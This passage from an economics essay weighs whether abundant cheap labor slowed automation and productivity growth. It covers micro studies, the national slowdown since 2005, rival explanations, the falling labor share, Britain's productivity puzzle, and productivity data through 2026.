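| Hornbeck and Naidu | Farm equipment and tractors | No | Value of crops per resident |
| Lewis | Factory machinery | No | No |
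| Hémous and colleagues | No | Automation patents | No |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Robots and other automation | Automation patents | Differences between industries |

Firms that merely put off buying a machine because labor is cheap can catch up when wages rise. But the damage might last longer if low wages also discourage inventors, because firms will then have fewer good machines to buy. Inventions also build on one another. Hémous and colleagues found that firms exposed to more knowledge about automation later patented more automation technology.

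Where researchers looked at productivity, the results partly support Avent. Hornbeck and Naidu estimated that by 1940 the value of crops per resident was about 45% higher in a fully flooded county than it would have been without the flood. This is a rough proxy for productivity, since not every resident farmed. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in aging countries, productivity improved in the industries best suited to automation, relative to other industries. But they noted in their 2018 working paper that in their model, aging could raise or lower overall productivity, even after firms respond by automating.

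A rough calculation from the immigration study suggests a small effect on productivity. If the number of dropouts per graduate rose by half, Lewis's estimate would imply about 6.6% less equipment per unit of output. Assuming that equipment earns 15% of income, standard growth accounting implies that output per worker would fall by about 1.2%, or roughly 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. The calculation leaves out the low-productivity jobs that Avent thought cheap labor would create, as well as any loss of inventions.

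Local results may also overstate or understate what would happen in a whole economy. Many families who left the Mississippi Delta went to Chicago and other cities, where they added to the supply of labor. Planters in a few dozen counties could buy tractors without affecting their price, but if employers everywhere wanted more machines at once, capital might become more expensive, as it does in Krugman's model. But a national shortage of workers would also give inventors a much larger market for labor-saving machines than a local shortage caused by one flood could.

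Most of this evidence also comes from farms and factories, but many of the jobs Avent had in mind are in shops and other services. If no machine can do the work yet, firms may respond to more expensive labor by providing less of the service, as farms responded by growing fewer strawberries after 1964.

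## What national statistics show

Studies of individual farms and factories cannot explain a slowdown across whole economies. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) reports that American output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016. Growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries for which the OECD had figures, and the average across the group fell from 2.3% to 1.1% a year. The financial crisis can't be the whole reason, because the slowdown began before 2008 and appears in almost every country even without the two worst years.

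Any explanation therefore needs a cause that was affecting many countries by the mid-2000s. Avent's global glut of labor qualifies, but so do several rival explanations.

### Weak inventions, slow adoption or faulty measurement

Gordon regards the computer boom of 1995 to 2004 as a brief interruption in a long decline. Avent based his objection about timing on figures for a longer period, which showed American output per person growing by 1.5% a year from 1891 to 1939, 2.7% from 1939 to 2000, and 0.9% from 2000 to 2013. The Economist pointed out that the slowdown after 2000 came as smartphones spread and robotics and machine intelligence improved quickly.

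These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The middle period combines the very fast growth after the Second World War with the slow growth that began in the 1970s, and a decline starting then fits Gordon's argument quite well. Output per person also falls when fewer people work, as happened in America after 2000. And Avent inferred that technology was speeding up from the new products he saw around him, while Gordon argues that such products matter less than electric light or the car did. The timing does show that productivity doesn't always rise as soon as important inventions appear, since electricity was already spreading during the slow period before 1939.

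Brynjolfsson and his co-authors thought adoption lags were the best explanation. A firm that buys a powerful new technology has to redesign its work, retrain its staff and write new software. This spending builds something of lasting value, but national accounts count little of it as output. Measured productivity can therefore stall while firms prepare and rise later, when the preparations increase output. In Avent's account, firms invest little during the slow years because labor is cheap, whereas the lag explanation holds that they invest heavily in ways that statisticians miss.

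The Economist cited John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, who found that the American productivity slowdown was concentrated in industries that make information technology or use it intensively. If displaced workers were dragging down the average, more of the slowdown would probably have appeared in the labor-intensive services that hired them. Fernald's finding fits more easily with the end of a one-off computer boom.

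Part of the productivity slowdown would be an illusion if official statistics were undercounting growth. Bruegel's *The puzzle of technical dis-employment and productivity slowdown* (2015), a roundup of the debate, includes an estimate by Jan Hatzius and Kris Dawsey that statisticians were missing about 0.7 percentage points of annual growth, mostly in software and free digital content. That would account for most of the fall in estimates of trend growth over the previous decade. Fernald thought the true figure was 0.1 or 0.2 points, and he put the slowdown in labor productivity at about 2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sided with Fernald, citing four studies that used different methods and data. GDP also missed benefits from earlier inventions, so measurement can explain a slowdown only if it has got worse.

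### Weak demand

Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived the idea of secular stagnation in 2013. He argued that the interest rate needed to balance saving and investment had fallen below what central banks could deliver. Rising inequality had shifted income to people who save a lot, while slower population growth and cheaper equipment meant firms needed to borrow less.

Avent's fourth effect overlaps with a demand-first account, because he also thought that low pay moved income toward savers. But he started with technology that displaces workers, while the demand-first account starts with weak spending, which leads firms to hire fewer people. Unemployment then holds wages down, and firms with few customers and cheap staff see little reason to buy machines. Cheap labor is then a symptom of weak spending, but wages, investment and productivity would look much the same as in Avent's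 account.

Verdoorn's law, the tendency for productivity to grow faster when output does, could explain how weak demand leads to weak productivity. Smith wrote on Noahpinion that Avent's version makes sense if one accepts some form of this law. When a reader suggested that automation could reduce demand enough to keep productivity flat, Smith replied that firms able to produce more with less would cut their inputs by more than their output. The reader answered that firms often keep more staff than they need because they are tired of layoffs or waiting for a recovery.

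In 2015 Summers described a puzzle similar to Avent's. Travelers needed much less help from airport ticket staff, and shoppers could pay without a cashier. Technology seemed to be putting people out of work, but he could not see how it could do so on a large scale without raising productivity, so he took mismeasurement more seriously. Adam Posen of the Peterson Institute for International Economics agreed that the combination was puzzling, and said he would trust the employment figures over GDP because workers are easier to count.

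Avent's theory explains only part of this puzzle. His displaced workers take poor jobs and lower average productivity, but Summers was worried about people who had stopped working. When less productive workers leave, the average rises, as in the example of the 100 workers. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower in 2016 than in 2000, so not everyone can have moved into poor jobs. For those who left work, Avent has to rely on his other effects, such as weak investment.

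### The falling labor share

The labor share of American business output was 65% in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that it had fallen to 53.0% by the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It fell by 1.6%, or a little under one percentage point, over the latest year, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

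Avent attributed the decline to automation and workers' weak bargaining power, both of which ought to affect most employers. David Autor and his co-authors tested a similar argument about automation in 2017. They reasoned that machines get cheaper for nearly every firm, so the labor share should fall in nearly all of them. In a passage Smith quoted, they reported that the average firm's labor share had barely fallen since 1982. The national share had fallen because business had moved toward large, very profitable "superstar" firms that spend little of their income on pay.

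Suppose ordinary firms pay 70% of their income to workers and superstars pay 40%. If superstars grow from 20% to 50% of the economy, the national labor share falls from 64% to 55%, even though no firm has changed the share it pays workers.

Smith suggested a way to combine this with Krugman's model. The superstars could be using the robot-heavy technique A, and the ordinary firms technique B. If B stops improving, business moves to the superstars, and the national labor share falls while each firm's stays the same. Cheap labor also fits the superstar evidence, because an ordinary firm that pays low wages for low-productivity work may still spend 70% of its income on staff. But the evidence counts against a simple version of Avent's third effect, in which employers everywhere use a stronger bargaining position to keep more of what their workers produce.

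### Germany, Japan and the role of policy

Campbell objected that inequality rose less in Germany and Japan, despite their use of robots. He also noted that most of the American increase was in incomes at the very top, whereas a glut of less-skilled workers would do more to widen the gap further down. He and Lester Lusher had found no link between how much industries upgraded their capital and how unequal their pay became. He blamed slow wage growth partly on the Federal Reserve, which had raised interest rates three times even though inflation was below target.

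Avent's safety-net condition offers a reply on wages, but it also implies that productivity should have held up better in countries with generous benefits, and productivity growth slowed in nearly every rich country. Average wages do not fit neatly either. From the early 1990s to 2012, real wages rose by 1.5% a year in Britain and 1% in America, but by only 0.6% in Germany and hardly at all in Japan, according to figures in The Economist. Averages do not show what happened to the lowest paid, and Germany's Hartz reforms came partway through the period. Even so, differences in the safety net better explain why inequality rose more in some countries than why productivity growth slowed in almost all of them.

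In *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, Mishel and Bivens (2017) blamed American wage stagnation on policy, including decisions about globalization, collective bargaining and how much unemployment to tolerate. Their main evidence was that most workers' pay rose well when automation was rapid (from the late 1940s to the mid-1970s and again around the late 1990s) and stagnated when it was slower (from 1973 to 1995 and after 2002).

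This pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that robots directly caused low pay, but Avent could argue that low pay slowed automation. Mishel and Bivens measured automation partly by productivity and investment, which should be weak under his theory when labor is cheap. He would then need to explain why labor stayed so plentiful after 2002 if machines were displacing fewer people. Trade is one possible answer. Using estimates by Acemoglu and Restrepo, Mishel and Bivens calculated that Chinese imports reduced American employment four times as fast as robots did between 1999 and 2007. At the upper end of those estimates, robots eliminated about 40,000 jobs a year. Avent counted globalization among the causes of abundant labor, so his mechanism could still hold, but technology would play a smaller part in it.

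### Britain after 2008

Britain, which Avent used as an example in 2014, once looked like the best national case of cheap labor holding back productivity. Official estimates at the time showed output per hour growing by only 0.2% a year in the decade after the financial crisis, down from 2.1% in the decade before. Martin (2026), who called the slowdown "apparent", noted that this "productivity puzzle" has occupied researchers and policymakers ever since.

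João Paulo Pessoa and John Van Reenen argued in 2014 that cheap labor was an important reason for weak productivity. Real wages had fallen and the crisis had made it more expensive to raise capital, so firms used more workers and less equipment. That supports Avent's point about investment, although the banking crisis caused part of the effect. Richard Blundell, Claire Crawford and Wenchao Jin, also in 2014, found that real wages had fallen within jobs, which suggests that a shift toward badly paid jobs was not the main reason for the decline. Changes in the makeup of the workforce could not explain it either. They also considered whether more people wanted work than in earlier recessions, which would fit a glut of labor.

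Office for National Statistics estimates show that multi-factor productivity (also called total factor productivity) reduced British output growth between 2008 and 2024. Weak investment does not in principle lower this measure, so it can't be the full explanation. Growth in low-productivity jobs might account for some of the rest.

The slowdown now looks smaller because in November 2026 British statisticians adopted a new way of estimating hours worked, which raises measured growth in output per hour since the crisis. *The boom in the denominator* (Du, 2026) reports that Josh Martin and Cliodhna Taylor had estimated that such a change would add 0.4 percentage points a year between 2010 and 2019. Growth would still be well below its earlier rate. The correction was to labor data, which Posen had trusted more than GDP.

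The new figures also change how Britain compares with other countries. The Office for National Statistics (2026) found that in the ten years to 2017, output per hour grew faster in Britain than in any other G7 economy except the United States, though it warned that methods differ between countries. Britain had this growth even though its labor became much cheaper in those years, which include the long fall in real wages.

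### The 2020s

If cheap labor slows productivity growth, scarce labor should speed it up, and the years after the pandemic are a rough test. American unemployment fell to 3.4% in early 2023, the lowest since 1969, and employers competed for low-paid workers. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found in 2023 that pay had risen fastest for the lowest-paid, undoing about a third of the increase in wage inequality since 1980.

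Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by 2.2% a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It grew by 2.1% over the latest year, according to preliminary figures.

But the timing within the decade gives Avent's argument less support. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) reported that annual productivity growth to early 2026 averaged 2.1% since the end of 2019 but only 1.4% since early 2021. Together these rates imply a jump of about 6% in the first five quarters, when the pandemic closed restaurants and hotels and put many low-paid people out of work. That jump would be a composition effect, in which average productivity rises because fewer low-paid workers are counted in it.

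Li (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, calculated in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* that output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. Combined with the 1.4% figure, this implies almost no growth from early 2021 to early 2023, when competition for low-paid workers was fiercest. By 2025, according to the Atlanta Fed's wage tracker, pay was rising more slowly for the lowest-paid workers than for the highest-paid. The delay does not rule out Avent's explanation, since firms need time to order and install machines, and inventors in the patent study took about two years to respond to higher wages. But other causes could also have raised productivity growth in that time.

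Li also separated total factor productivity from the other sources of growth, which are more capital per worker, more intensive use of existing capacity, and a more skilled or experienced workforce.

| US business sector, annual growth | Output per hour | Total factor productivity | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3 points |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 points |
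| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 1.8 points |

Most of the recent improvement came from investment and fuller use of capacity, which contributed 1.3 points a year after early 2023, nearly double their earlier contribution. Avent would expect firms that are short of workers to invest more. But investment in data centers and other AI infrastructure has also surged, and companies build data centers because they expect demand for AI, regardless of what cashiers are paid.

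Recent pay and demand fit Avent's argument less well. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about half as fast as productivity, so labor was not becoming more expensive relative to what it produced. The labor share was at a record low, which in his theory should weaken demand. Yet inflation was 3.7% in July, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its main interest rate above its existing range of 3.5–3.75%. Although higher energy prices caused some of the inflation, and spending on AI may be making up for weak wage income, these are not the conditions of secular stagnation.

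In Britain, output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 8.8% above its 2019 average, a rise of about 1.2% a year. It grew by 2.5% in the latest year, as output rose by 2.0% and hours fell by 0.5%. Before the new method came in, Du cited a calculation by the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, that 77% of the recent improvement in productivity growth came from slower growth in hours.

Low-paid work had also become more expensive for British employers, because the government raised both the minimum wage and employers' payroll taxes in April 2025. Employment in hotels and restaurants fell by 2.8% in the year to July 2026, compared with 0.3% in the whole economy. If a weak restaurant closes and a better-run one hires its staff, average productivity rises even though neither restaurant has improved. Avent's theory predicts this when bad jobs become less profitable to offer. Du thought the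 published data could not show whether firms themselves had become more productive.

AI is another possible cause in both countries. *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) repeats a suggestion from the *Financial Times* that AI contributed to Britain's latest growth, but does not estimate by how much. In the United States, Li compared industries' contributions to productivity growth in 2024–2025 with those in 2006–2019. AI adoption was highest in professional services, information, finance and education, but of these four, only professional services contributed more in the later period. The comparison stops at the end of 2025, so it misses any effect of the more capable systems released in 2026.

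The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of fast and slow growth. Using data to the end of 2025, it estimated a 57% probability that America had entered a fast period based on labor productivity, but only 21% based on total factor productivity. The two measures diverged in a similar way in the mid-1990s, before the computer boom was clear in the data.

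AI can also raise labor productivity before it helps anyone work better, because a new data center increases the amount of capital per hour worked. National totals combine this effect with gains from using AI and any response to scarce labor. Economists would need to compare firms that had similar access to AI but faced different wages to separate these effects.
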